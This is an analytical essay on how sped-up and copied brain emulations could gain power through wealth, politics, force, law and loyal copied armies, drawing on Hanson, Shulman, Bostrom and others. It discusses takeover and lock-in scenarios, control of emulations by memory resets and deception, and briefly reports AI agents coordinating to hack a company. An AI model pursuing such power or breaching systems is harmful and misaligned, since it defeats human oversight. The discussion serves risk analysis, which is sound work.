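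Hanson had a separate reason to think that AGI was far away. In a talk about his book, he said that AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience typically told him that their field had come 5% to 10% of the way to human-level ability in that time. At that rate, reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries in total. AI has since moved much faster. A reader of Muehlhauser's page, J Storrs Hall, anticipated this in 2016. Hall agreed that a sudden takeover by one AI was unlikely, but questioned the assumption that emulation would come before AI. He argued that once AI began to work, it would attract money and talent that would bring further results, as happened with aviation after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in France.

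Even under the old estimate, the age of emulations would have been short. If AGI needed another 200 to 400 years of ordinary research and 99% of that was thinking, emulations at S = 1,000 would finish it in about two to four and a half years. Hanson told Caplan that the age of emulations would last a year or two. He sees it as a lasting civilization only in subjective time, since two years at S = 1,000 would feel as long as the time since the Roman Empire. He and Salamon therefore disagree less about how soon the age of emulations would end than about what would happen during it. If progress depends on hardware as much as Hanson says, emulated researchers would spend much of their time waiting for chips, and AGI would arrive later than calculated here.

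### What the danger does and doesn't need

The danger doesn't require AI that surpasses humans. A ruthless person with a large enough speedup could do serious harm in a world without AGI. But such a world is unlikely to last many years after fast emulations appear, because they would be so well suited to building AGI. AGI would therefore probably affect the outcome, even if it played no part in causing the danger.

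The danger doesn't require minds that think better than people either, if the speedup is large and the harm is one that people already know how to cause. At S = 1,000 and above, the extra time for planning would make fraud, manipulation and political conspiracy much harder to stop. The case that speed is enough is weaker for harms that depend on a scientific breakthrough, and weaker still for permanent control of the world. Anyone attempting that would have to defeat every group with its own weapons, computers and emulations, and planning alone might not be enough.

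Whether the danger requires superintelligence depends on the definition. By Chalmers's definition it doesn't, because an emulation of an average person remains at human level even at a speedup of a million. By Bostrom's definition, danger from speed alone does require superintelligence, because the speedups that make the argument from human motives convincing are about the same as those that make a mind a speed superintelligence. An emulation at S = 5 isn't a superintelligence by any of these definitions, and its speed would give it only a modest advantage over a well-staffed office. It might still be dangerous if it belonged to a head of state or the owner of a very large company, but mostly because of the power that person already had.

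## How could a gap in speed become a gap in power?

Thinking faster doesn't by itself give anyone power. An emulation in a data center can't buy a factory, pass a law or win a war unless it has money, an office, weapons or legal rights, or works for someone who does. Speed could help it gain these things and get more out of them. But somebody else may own the machine it runs on. The owner can switch the emulation off, so the extra power may go to the owner instead.

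### Wealth

An emulation with some capital could work out what a new design or a badly run company is worth, patent or buy it before anyone else notices, and spend the profit on hardware and more investments of this kind. This would work only while the emulation can find opportunities mainly by thinking and courts protect what it owns.

A fast emulation could use patents to gain power over its competitors. In most countries a patent goes to the first person to file and lasts up to 20 years. Over one weekend, an emulation at S = 1,000 would have five and a half years to study an industry and write up the next likely improvements. If it filed for patents on them on Monday, it could charge competitors to use them until the patents expired. Hanson suggests that emulations might change patents from property to liability, which would presumably let anyone use an invention by compensating the inventor.

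Getting rich enough to dominate other people would still take years. The world's households own very roughly $500 trillion. Someone who started with $1 billion and doubled their share of that wealth every year would need nearly 16 years to own a tenth of it, and someone who started with $100 billion would need nine. Returns like that are unheard of for a large fund, and they would be hard to hide. Competitors would copy the investor's methods, sellers would raise their prices, and regulators would have several years to step in.

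Thinking faster may also earn people less money than expected. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* (2013) doubts that thinking speed is a major limit on how many good ideas people have. Hanson expects an economy of emulations to grow extremely fast, but mostly because factories could make workers as quickly as they make machines, and he says that running faster shouldn't add much to growth. But power depends on how large a share of the economy someone owns, and a patent or a takeover can increase one person's share even if total output stays the same. People who are already very rich are best placed to use speed this way.

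### Politics

Suppose a parliament of 650 members adjourns at six on Thursday evening and meets again at two on Monday afternoon. An emulation at S = 1,000 would experience ten and a half years in between. If it worked eight of every 24 hours it experienced, it could spend 47 hours on each member, reading their speeches, working out what they want and drafting an amendment to win their vote. An emulation at S = 5 working the same schedule could spend 14 minutes on each member.

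A lobby group with 1,000 staff could match the emulation's hours if everyone worked through the weekend. But if a thousand people were planning to mislead a parliament, one of them would probably tell a journalist. The emulation could do the planning alone, without sharing the details with anyone.

The emulation would still need a minister to sponsor its bill and members willing to listen, and they would listen at human speed. Spending half an hour with each of the 650 members would take 325 hours, so the emulation would have to rely on letters, allies or copies of itself. Members who feel rushed can vote no or delay the bill for a month, however good the arguments are. Speed is therefore more useful for blocking a law than for passing one, because the emulation could raise a new and plausible objection to every draft.

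A speed advantage is also more useful to someone who already governs. Hanson thinks strong central rule would be easier among emulations, partly because leaders could run faster than everyone else. Dictators have always depended on subordinates who could hide things from them. A ruler at S = 1,000 could spend eight subjective hours each calendar day on each of 1,000 senior officials, checking their reports against one another.

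Distance would limit this kind of supervision. A signal takes at least a fifteenth of a second to reach the other side of the planet, so a ruler would wait more than two minutes for a reply at S = 1,000, and about 37 hours at S = 1,000,000. *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* raises the question of how much delay a society of fast emulations could tolerate before it broke into smaller units, and mentions that poor communications helped to break up the Roman Empire. But the empire lasted for centuries even though its emperors waited weeks for news from the frontier, so a delay of two minutes would hardly stop a determined ruler.

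### Force

A missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive would leave an emulation at S = 1,000 three weeks to decide how to respond. That extra time could prevent a war, since the emulation could discover that the warning was false. Thinking faster could also help someone start a war, by giving them years to plan for whatever a rival government might decide.

Speed would also help with designing weapons, but manufacturing and testing them would take as long as before. Breaking into computers involves much less waiting, because an attacker can study software and practise on a private copy. AI programs already break into computers. In July 2026, a thousand of OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, coordinating on an improvised message board (Krakovna, 2026). An emulation that tried something similar would probably face AI defenders at least as fast as itself.

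Bostrom and Shulman point out that attacks on digital populations could be more profitable than ordinary wars. An army that massacres a population destroys the economy it might have captured, but an attacker who replaces the minds in a data center can leave the hardware intact and keep whatever it produces. Hanson thinks that poverty would make war among emulations more likely, that their age would make it less likely, and that large cities would mean fewer small wars but more big ones.

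A fast emulation would still be vulnerable to physical attack. At S = 1,000 it would need millions of chips, and a data center of that size is easy to find and impossible to hide quickly. A government could bomb it or cut off its electricity without outthinking it. Nuclear retaliation doesn't require fast thinking either, as long as some weapons survive and the people in charge of them have their orders.

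A patient attacker might avoid that danger by growing first. Bostrom and Shulman, writing about digital populations competing for resources in space, think that rivals may be more likely to race for overwhelming military dominance than to attack early and suffer heavy losses. Once one side is far stronger, it can get its way with few losses, perhaps by threats alone. This would work only if its economy grew much faster than its rivals' and the rivals failed to react while they still could.

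### Law

Legislators set contract periods, prison sentences and terms of office for people who all live at the same speed. If speeds differ, courts have to decide which clock to use. The table shows how much that choice matters at S = 1,000.

| Legal period | What the emulation experiences if courts count calendar time | Calendar time that passes if courts count subjective time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days to cancel a purchase | 38 years | 20 minutes |
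| 4-year term of office | 4,000 years | 35 hours |
| 18 years to reach adulthood | 18,000 years | 6.6 days |
| 20-year patent | 20,000 years | 7.3 days |
| 30-year prison sentence | 30,000 years | 11 days |

Neither calendar time nor subjective time works for every legal time limit. Under calendar time, a fast buyer would have subjective decades to look for a better offer before canceling. Under subjective time, a murderer could be free in 11 calendar days, and an elected emulation would face the voters every day and a half. A fast person would gain most if patents ran on calendar time and punishments on subjective time. If legislators took a calendar year to close a loophole, an emulation at S = 1,000 would have a thousand subjective years to use it and look for others.

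Some philosophers have considered counting both clock time and subjective time. *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?*, an essay about moral value, suggests that a mind running ten times as fast might be only eight times as important. A court could adopt a similar compromise, but it would still have to choose the numbers, and its choice would favor one side.

Speed could also give governments new power over prisoners. After a couple received life sentences for murdering a four-year-old boy, Roache's *Enhanced punishment* discussed how technology might make such sentences longer, though she later added that she doesn't advocate these methods. Complex (2014) quotes her example of a prisoner whose mind runs at a million times human speed and who serves a 1,000-year sentence in eight and a half hours. Wrongful convictions would be almost impossible to correct, because even if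 new evidence turned up the next morning, the prisoner would already have served the full sentence.

Legal loopholes are easier to fix than a lost war. Contracts and laws can set limits in both calendar time and the time an emulation experiences. Hanson expects some legal work to become easier, because archived copies of a person could show what they knew and intended. The danger would be much greater if fast emulations also wrote the laws or chose the judges.

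Sandberg raises a different legal problem in *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014). Human rights usually depend on dealing with other people and with institutions, and emulations can't do that if they run at a very different speed from everyone else. He concludes that emulated people need access to real-time interaction, and perhaps a right to contact with the world outside their simulation.

In *Random Rights Are Bad*, Hanson replies that such a right would take away options. Cost rises in proportion to speed, so an emulation that could only afford to run at a thousandth of human speed would need about a thousand times as much money to exist lawfully. One of his readers answers that emulations could waive the right. Another compares Hanson's view to letting rich people live on a private island, even though this keeps poorer people away from them. The comparison leaves out the most important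 effect of speed, which is that slower people can lose the chance to object. People on the mainland can still read the islanders' proposals and object before anything happens, but a group at S = 1,000 could debate a decision for six weeks of its own time and carry it out, all within about an hour of ordinary time, before slower people had heard of it.

### Who controls the hardware?

Even a fast emulation may depend for its survival on hardware that someone else controls. In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg warns that anyone with access to the computer could erase, change or secretly copy the emulation. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, compares this dependence to a small child's, except that it could last for the emulation's whole life. He starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, in which one person is vulnerable to another if they need something to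 flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. An emulation needs computing power, so it fits this definition if only one company will provide it.

In *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) illustrate how little speed might help with the example of Emma, an emulation that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. During one stage of testing, Emma lives through about ten million subjective years in just under two calendar years. If a single copy experienced all of it, she ran at more than five million times human speed. Yet she never uses that time for herself, because the company regularly erases her memory, partly so that she can't make plans against it. It also tricks her into thinking she has escaped. For office work, it prefers her to believe she has just woken from a nap after a pleasant vacation.

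An owner could also use saved copies to win arguments. *The Impact of Running People on Computers* observes that an emulation can be reset to a saved state and asked the same question several times, with different information each time. An employer could rehearse a wage negotiation with a hundred copies of the worker, find the lowest offer any of them accepted, and then make the original that offer. Bostrom and Shulman expect that experiments on exact copies could reveal psychological weaknesses that every copy shares.

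The owner has a weakness too, which is the inability to keep up. At S = 1,000, an emulation does 11 months of thinking in an eight-hour day, far more than anyone could check that evening. The owner could pause the emulation while reading its work, but that costs speed. If the owner spends r hours checking each subjective hour of work, the effective speedup is

1/(1/S + r).

With only 36 seconds of checking per hour of work, r is 0.01 and the effective speedup falls from 1,000 to 91. It can't exceed 100, however large S is. An owner racing rivals would be tempted to check less and trust the emulation more. AI programs could do the checking faster, but then the owner would have to trust them.

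Who gains power depends on who the emulation works for. A head of state might have 50 emulated advisers running at S = 5. Their hardware would cost about $17.5 billion a year at $2 per chip per hour, which a large state could afford. They would do no more thinking than 250 people, so the ruler would gain little from their speed and much more from their obedience. Human officials can resign, leak documents or refuse to take part in a coup. If an emulated adviser refused, a technician could restore the version from the week before and word the order differently. But the technicians could also tamper with the advisers without telling the ruler. Bostrom and Shulman want several groups in society to jointly supervise AI military and security forces, to prevent coups.

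In a company, managers would hold most of the power at first, but emulated workers could bargain if they could leave. Chomanski distrusts protection by a single regulator, since regulators can be selfish or ignorant too. He proposes that emulations pay competing agencies to protect them, or choose their citizenship, so that no one provider has complete power over them. His idea would work better for a mature industry than for the first emulations, which might find only a few companies with 20,000 chips to spare. Unlike human workers, emulations would also have to transfer their brain data to leave. Sending 4 petabytes over a 100-gigabit connection takes almost four days, and the old employer could secretly keep a copy.

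A free emulation would have to own its hardware or have firm legal rights over it. Sandberg recommends this because the hardware is in a sense the emulation's body, and he also suggests encryption and tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski objects that such rights would depend on the same kinds of imperfect people they are meant to guard against. Even a free emulation would need other people to supply electricity and make repairs. Still, a billionaire who owned a data center and employed loyal technicians would be much harder to stop than Emma.

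The rights that would protect emulations could therefore make some of them more dangerous. io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* lists several proposed rights, including a right not to be shut down against one's will and a right to conceal one's mental states. Either would have protected Emma. They would also protect a fast emulation that was planning a coup, unless courts could order a search or a pause, as they can now order searches and arrests, and could act very quickly.

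### Could an early lead become permanent?

Dictatorships often weaken when the dictator grows old or dies and his followers fight over who comes next. The career advice organization 80,000 Hours warns in its profile of emulation that digital people wouldn't die or physically age. Their values could therefore stay in place for a very long time. In the worst case, the result could be stable totalitarianism.

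A ruler could become an emulation, or keep an emulated version of himself in power, with backups in several places. He could then fill the police and army with minds committed to his rule. Bostrom and Shulman think exact copying could keep such minds faithful to almost any cause, including tyranny or the protection of minorities. If his subjects were also emulations, he could program their virtual world to reset to an earlier state whenever an opposition movement became too strong. The subjects wouldn't remember having rebelled, and only someone outside the system could help them.

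Mental aging could still weaken such a ruler. Bradley and Saad assume that Emma works much worse after more than a hundred subjective years without a reset, and at S = 1,000 a subjective century passes in about five weeks. A ruler who wanted to last would therefore run slowly except in emergencies, or return now and then to a younger saved version of himself. Each reset would erase some experience but also restore his earlier values, which is what would make his rule permanent. Even a rigid ruler might survive if he had no rivals left to exploit his mistakes.

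Before then, rivals would have good reasons to think they could catch up. They could buy similar chips, hire away engineers and copy designs without repeating all the research. 80,000 Hours expects researchers to emulate simple animals such as roundworms before humans, which would give other countries some warning. Several weaker countries could also combine their resources. If the leader were already close to the maximum possible speed, a rival could soon match it.

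How long a lead lasts depends heavily on how fast economies grow. Suppose a second country follows the same path as the first, one year behind. If both economies grow at 3% a year, the leader's is only 3% larger. If they double every year, it is twice as large. If they double every month, as Hanson thinks an economy of emulations might, it is 4,096 times as large. The leader keeps that ratio until growth slows, so it has plenty of time to stop the other country from catching up. If growth stayed as slow as it is today, a speed advantage alone would probably not last. It could become permanent if the leader used it to start growing much faster or to take control of the hardware that rivals needed.

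*3. Uploading*, a post in a series on AI and ethics, argues that it is a dangerous mistake to worry less about the mind in charge because it came from a human being, since having human desires doesn't make a mind care what other humans want. The post uses "aligned" for an agent that wants only what is best for the people it serves, and no human meets that standard. Its author expects that if people upload themselves and race to improve their minds, the winner will rule everyone, including most of the other emulations.

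That scenario involves more than speed, since the racers also make themselves more intelligent. The standard is also higher than any society applies to its officials, who can be selfish as long as courts, colleagues and voters can restrain them. A reader of the post replies that troublesome emulations could be powered down, which is true while someone else controls the power supply. The post's author also argues that technologically advanced societies can't safely keep a large oppressed class, because a few angry people with technical skills could do enormous damage. That threat might protect biological humans for a while, but it would do less to protect emulations whose owner can delete them.

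The post also expresses doubt that emulated dictators would be satisfied with virtual palaces and servants, because dictators want power over other people, and almost none retire, since they have made too many enemies to give up power safely. A dictator who didn't age would have even less reason to retire, because his enemies might not age either.

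## What does the ability to copy minds add to speed?

Seizing a country usually takes the cooperation of thousands of people, which copying a mind might supply but thinking faster does not. Once an emulation exists as a file, its owner can load it onto as many machines as can run it, and each copy starts with the same memories, skills and loyalties. Salamon lists copying, speedup and easier coordination among clones as separate reasons why digital minds could bring rapid change. These are worth keeping separate because some of the worst possibilities require no speedup.

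### One fast mind or several copies

Speed and copies use the same computers. If an owner runs n copies at speedup S, and each copy costs m for memory and c for computing at human speed, the bill per clock hour is

n(m + cS).

Running n copies at S times human speed gives their owner nS hours of thinking per hour. Ten copies at S = 5 think as much as one at S = 50, but need ten times the memory. By djbinder's figures, one emulation on present chips needs 20,000 H100-equivalents at either S = 1 or S = 5, so replacing one copy at S = 5 with five at human speed would take 100,000. An early owner would therefore run the first copy as fast as its chips allowed before paying for a second.

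An owner with 200,000 chips could run either one emulation at nearly S = 50 or ten at S = 5. The single fast emulation is better for a long proof or a secret plan, while the ten copies are better for work that happens in many places or at the pace of the outside world. For example, ten copies can supervise ten drug trials at once, but a faster emulation can't shorten a trial.

The owner could also train one fast emulation and then copy it. At S = 50, the emulation would finish a three-year training course in 22 days. The owner could then save it and use the same chips to run ten trained copies at S = 5.

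Copies, like any large team, can't speed up work whose steps must be done in order. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes. Trammell is writing about AI researchers, but his point also applies to emulated ones, as does his warning that identical minds share the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

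In an election, though, the number of copies could matter more than their speed. If every emulation had a vote, a candidate could win by making enough copies. Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly. He thinks weighting votes by speed might be feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. With that weighting, ten copies at S = 5 would have the same total vote as one at S = 50.

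### Copies that accept deletion

Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favor what he calls superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion to serve the group's aims. He made a similar case about intelligent software in general in a 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, and compared such groups to social insects and to the cells of a body.

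Shulman begins with the idea of replacing tired emulations with rested copies. Operators could save an emulation when it works best, start a copy from that state for each short job and delete the copy afterward. He thinks this could multiply output several times for jobs that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, one copy would first study the background, and operators would then save it and use copies of that version for the separate parts. At S = 1,000, a machine doing hour-long jobs one after another would go through 24,000 copies a day. Members of a superorganism wouldn't object to being one of these copies, though most people presumably would.

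The same willingness would allow experiments on minds. Shulman imagines teaching thousands or millions of copies in different ways, testing them, using the best as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. Operators could also alter the brain software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. He expects most alterations to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Some improvements would work only for the person they were tested on, so a group of copies made from one person could build up a lead that other groups couldn't reproduce.

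Adding more copies to these experiments brings diminishing returns. If test results follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 copies will score about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million only about 4.9. Repeating the selection many times could achieve far more, but the rounds have to run one after another, so educational breeding needs speed as well as many copies. Twenty rounds of a five-year course take a century at S = 1, twenty years at S = 5 and about five weeks at S = 1,000.

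The most important part of Shulman's argument for questions of power is about loyalty. Operators could put copies of one saved emulation through psychological tests and staged situations, and watch the software directly, until they knew its motives well. They could then start any number of further copies with the same motives. Experience might change a copy's mind, so each would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh copy. Hanson adds that emulations who couldn't tell a staged situation from a real one would be especially loyal when something unusual happened, since it might be a test.

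Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a stored mind could give its opinion on choices nobody had foreseen when it was saved, which a written constitution can't do, and that digital error correction would protect the file from damage.

### Why such groups might win

Accepting deletion may be less unusual than it sounds. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an exact duplicate elsewhere. More than a third thought or leaned toward thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies. This is only limited support, because the copies that outlive a deleted copy lack some of its memories, while the duplicate in the survey has all of the person's. But other people might accept deletion for a cause, as soldiers accept death. Even someone who cared only about their own future copies would want those copies to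 care about one another, and could train them to.

Even if only some emulations felt this way, competition could push out the others once wages fall to about the cost of hardware. Suppose an hour of hardware costs $10. In that hour, an ordinary emulation handles two insurance claims and a superorganism's rested copy handles three. If competition pushes the price down to the superorganism's cost, $3.33 a claim, the ordinary emulation earns $6.67 an hour and can't pay for its hardware.

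Shulman also expects superorganisms to limit how many copies they make, so that prices stay high enough to pay for their experiments. They could do this without patents or courts, since every member would want the group to profit. But if a superorganism kept its price above $5 a claim, the ordinary emulations it was supposed to drive out could stay in business. Those emulations would disappear only if several superorganisms competed, or if one chose to undercut everyone.

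Shulman doubts that a country's ban on the practice would last if a rival's economy doubled every few weeks, because the rival would soon be rich enough to dominate it. He adds that a society of superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. In his example, two powers have weapons of mass destruction, and whichever strikes first will completely destroy the other but lose 90% of its own people to retaliation. That would be a disaster for ordinary individuals, but he writes that for a superorganism it would be like the deletions that happen every working day, because it could soon use the spoils of war to build new hardware and replace the lost members.

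The example shows how copying could weaken deterrence, but it doesn't account for the hardware. Growing back from 10% to full size takes 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months if the economy doubles monthly and 78 years if it grows at 3% a year. A completely destroyed enemy would also have few data centers left to capture, and a third power might attack during the rebuilding. Hanson similarly points out that emulations needn't fear death in war but would still fear the destruction. Deterrence would probably survive wherever rebuilding was slow.

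### Staffing a state, or a treaty

Bostrom uses the word "singleton" for a single decision-maker that is at the top of the world order and faces no effective rival. Shulman thinks superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create, and he sees both danger and hope in this.

The danger is that a government could staff its army, bureaucracy and police with billions of copies of one trusted mind. Shulman suggests there could be one copy for each of the remaining residents. A ruler wouldn't have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd if every soldier was a copy of someone who had already agreed to do so in a thousand tests. Shulman points out that the same staff could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on dangerous weapons. What they enforced would depend on who chose the mind to copy.

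This kind of policing is a long way off. Giving each resident of a country of 10 million an emulated officer would take 200 billion H100-equivalents (20,000 per officer), about 5,000 times the world's present stock. If each officer ran at S = 5 and watched five people in turn, it would still take 1,000 times the stock. A few hundred copies in senior posts would need far less computing power, and might be enough to control human subordinates.

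The copies also wouldn't have to come from someone willing to die for a group. Caplan expects owners to copy the most docile people (Econlib, 2016), and he adds in another Econlib post that these emulations would belong to their owners' teams rather than form their own clans. If he is right, a ruler could get reliable staff by choosing the right person to scan, without relying on Shulman's theory of superorganisms.

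Copying minds could also help hostile states enforce treaties. Suppose two such states, each run by copies from a different superorganism, want to ban a dangerous technology but don't trust each other's inspectors. Shulman proposes joint inspection teams with a copy from each side. Each team would run inside an open-source program designed to prevent tampering. All its members would see the same sensor data, and any of them could raise the alarm. The program would allow only short, public messages, to limit the use of hidden codes, and the operators would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier state so that they couldn't carry military secrets home. If enough states joined, the arrangement would amount to a singleton.

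Hanson describes a simpler version, in which two short-lived copies study secret information inside a sealed system and send out a single yes or no. Both schemes assume that a state can trust the computer its inspectors run on, even on a rival's territory, where a host able to tamper with the computer could edit the inspectors.

Shulman thinks emulations might accept such extraordinary measures to escape ruinous competition with one another. He would therefore try to make the first emulations benevolent, through careful selection, testing and upbringing, before anyone copies them in large numbers.

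### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson agrees that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, but doubts that they gain much from this or that shared values are easy to achieve. He points to history, in which evolution and human institutions have produced close agreement within a single brain or a small team, less within a firm or a family, and little within a nation or a species. This is good evidence about people and animals but weaker evidence about emulations, because no nation has ever been able to create a million citizens by copying one mind.

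He also says that minds with identical aims can still coordinate badly. That seems right, since a thousand copies who all want to protect the same ruler may disagree about who is threatening him, especially after a week in different cities.

Hanson's next objection is that a mind's values may not be separable from the rest of it. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the changes could take a lot of work. Shulman's method mostly avoids this problem, since operators save the whole mind and never have to locate its values. But the method loses some of what the copies learn, and Hanson objects to that too. Copies that adapt to different jobs become better at them, but there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. Shulman could answer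 that operators can save each specialist, but they would then have to test the loyalty of hundreds of different minds and retest them whenever the work changed. The objection is serious for a research laboratory but much less so for a checkpoint, where a guard can do the same job every day.

Hanson argues that evolution has long been adapting human minds to work in loyal teams, so making them even more loyal would probably make them worse at something else, such as thinking flexibly. I find this less persuasive, because people already differ greatly in obedience, and a ruler could copy an unusually loyal person without changing the mind at all. The resulting police force might be less imaginative, but few dictators would mind.

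Hanson's best economic argument is that ordinary contracts could achieve most of the gains Shulman describes. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Emulations would already need property rights to protect them from copies of other people, and extending those rights to dealings among copies of the same person would cost little. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson describes short-lived copies doing most of the work. He therefore accepts much of what Shulman says about productivity, and mainly disputes whether those gains require devotion to a group.

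But contracts need someone to enforce them. They can replace loyalty in an office, but not in the police force that enforces the contracts, or between two states with no court above them. In his reply, Hanson quotes Shulman's war example and the plan for replacing copies before they drift, but he says little about a government staffed this way or about joint inspection.

He concludes that Shulman has shown at most that organizations of emulations would be somewhat larger than ours. In a later addition, he grants that everyone doing a certain range of jobs might be a copy of one intensely trained worker, and that these copies would coordinate a bit better as a result, but he sees no reason for this to extend to larger scales. This is a strong argument against the idea that competition alone would produce a single world-spanning superorganism. It is less reassuring about the risk of a coup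 in one country, which would need only a loyal army and police.

### Breeding cleverer emulations

Shulman's experiments could aim to increase intelligence as well as productivity, and operators would not need to understand how the brain works. They could make small random changes to many copies, give them all a hard test, keep the best and repeat, much as breeders improved cattle before anyone knew about genes. Salamon argues that if evolution could try variations on brains, people can too, and that a version that works can be copied at once to all available hardware.

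A test of intelligence doesn't measure kindness or honesty. A change that raised the score but made the copy slightly less concerned about other people would pass, and later changes would build on it. Salamon warns that edited brains could become "inhuman fast". If, to take an invented figure, each successful change had a 5% chance of doing serious, unnoticed damage to the emulation's values, the chance of at least one such failure after 30 changes would be 79%. Careful operators could test character on the same copies they use to test ability, but some faults might appear only after years, and the emulation would be getting better at hiding them.

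The people most likely to breed copies of themselves may be poorly suited to it. Early scanning would destroy the brain and might fail, which would discourage cautious volunteers. Among those who went ahead, only people untroubled by making many mentally damaged copies of themselves would go on to breed them. An employer or a government could choose more careful people, but only if it weren't in a hurry.

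Groups could reduce the danger by leaving a long time between rounds, so that each slightly cleverer generation could look for a safer method, or by stopping after a modest gain. Either would work only if everyone with the technology did the same. Shulman fears that competition would instead force groups to adopt alterations that raised productivity at some risk of insanity or changed values, because those who refused would fall behind.

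### What competition could remove

Many profitable changes might together do obvious harm, even if no single one did. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways minds could keep getting more productive while everything people care about disappeared.

In one scenario, emulations learn to connect parts of their minds to parts of other minds. An emulation might stop doing its own arithmetic and rent a module for it, then do the same for language, and finally for decisions about its own life. Those who preferred to do their own thinking would lose out to more efficient competitors. The result might be a rich and complicated society in which nobody was conscious. In the other scenario, the emulations remain conscious but have no time for friendship, music or jokes, because constant drudgery pays better.

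Bostrom doesn't predict either outcome. He says modules might have to fit each other so closely that a human-sized mind would still be the best way to combine them. He also gives several reasons to doubt that play and art would survive as advertisements of ability, as a peacock's tail does, even though only a capable mind can spare the resources for them. Emulations don't need to attract mates to reproduce, and an auditor could inspect an emulation's abilities directly, which would take fewer resources than a display. Some displays also aren't worth preserving, such as the ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed their own wealth.

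Hanson is more optimistic about the lives of poor emulations. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, another set of notes for the reading group on Bostrom's book, he says they would work long hours but needn't suffer hunger, cold or illness, and would live in surroundings we would call luxurious. Another reader answers that emulations who cared about luxury would lose to those who didn't, if luxury distracted them from work at all. Hanson replies that surroundings can be luxurious without being distracting. Who is right depends on how much inefficiency could survive competition, which nobody can know yet.

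Property rights might let the old kind of mind survive on its savings while its share of the world shrank. Bostrom would still count that as a disaster, because the world's resources could have supported better lives. He would prefer to tax the harmful ways of living and subsidize the good ones. But a country that did this alone would grow more slowly than its rivals, so he concludes that only a singleton could do it for long. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a stable alliance, though he admits that it could also be an oppressive regime that nobody could remove. The loyal copies Shulman describes would make either the good or the oppressive kind easier to build.

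### Which of these dangers need speed?

If a law or a technical limit held every emulation to S = 1, most of the dangers of copying would remain.

| Danger | With every emulation at S = 1 | What a large speedup adds |
|---|---|---|
| An army and police force of loyal copies | Remains | Little for guards and soldiers, more for supervising officials |
| Groups that accept deletion drive out other workers | Remains | Little, since growth depends on the supply of hardware |
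| A war in which the victor loses 90% of its people | Remains if rebuilding is quick | More time to plan the attack |
| Breeding cleverer emulations | Remains for changes that a short test can judge | Makes it practical to select for results that take years to appear |
| Competition removes what people value | Remains | Less time for slower people to notice and respond |
| Planning and acting before others can respond | Mostly disappears | Creates the danger |

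Soldiers are the clearest case where copying would matter even without a speedup. An emulated soldier would need a drone or a robot body, and thinking faster would not make either move faster. Running at human speed (S = 1) would be enough for most of what an army does.

At ordinary speed, though, a plotter would still need months or years to build the data centers and robots for a loyal army of copies, and voters, courts and foreign governments could see the construction. A plotter at S = 1,000 could prepare for each of their reactions, and copying would solve the problem of finding accomplices who won't talk.

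## Does the order of inventions change the risk?

A plotter who wants to run an army of copies needs data centers, and other people can watch the construction. If the data centers already exist when the first emulation works, there is much less construction to watch.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that the risk of catastrophe from brain emulation probably depends on the order in which the research leading up to it succeeds. Broadly, they think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They are less sure that it would be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. They also suggest that the danger depends on whether people can keep computers secure, which affects whether the software should be open to everyone.

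### Slow computers and gradual change

Suppose a company spends $350 million a year on chips, enough in 2026 to rent the hardware for one emulation at S = 5. If the first emulation worked now, the company would gain the thinking of about five people. If the price of computing then halved every two years, the same budget would run two emulations in 2028, four in 2030 and about 1,000 in 2046. Legislators, rival companies and workers would have twenty years to see what emulations do and to respond.

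Now suppose that hardware improves just as quickly, but nobody has a working brain model until 2046. The company can run 1,000 emulations as soon as its technicians have copied the file. It could instead run fewer emulations much faster, if the chips can exchange messages quickly enough. Everyone else has to adjust within weeks to a change that would otherwise have taken two decades. A hardware overhang is a stock of computers large enough to run many emulations, or fast ones, on the day the first emulation works.

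An early arrival leaves governments less time to prepare, but a few slow emulations would show them which laws they need. Governments seldom write detailed laws for machines that nobody has built, so they might not use an extra twenty years to decide who may own an emulation or which clock the courts should use. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) summarizes a similar point that Sandberg made about AI at a 2019 workshop. He thought the worst case was a technology that works reasonably well until it suddenly becomes dangerous and nobody can avoid the danger any more, so he would rather meet the problem early, while it is still manageable.

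Another objection is that slow, expensive computers would restrict emulation to governments and very large companies, while cheap ones could spread power more widely by letting far more people run emulations. This is true if the method spreads quickly. But if one group keeps it secret for a year, cheap hardware lets that group run thousands of emulations while everyone else has none.

### Which technology arrives last

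Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how large an overhang might be. He simulated 100,000 possible futures, which varied in how much detail an emulation must include, how fast computing progresses, and the budget for the computers, from $1 million to $1 billion. He also drew random dates for success in scanning and in the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a running model. The first emulation appears when computing, scanning and neuroscience are all ready.

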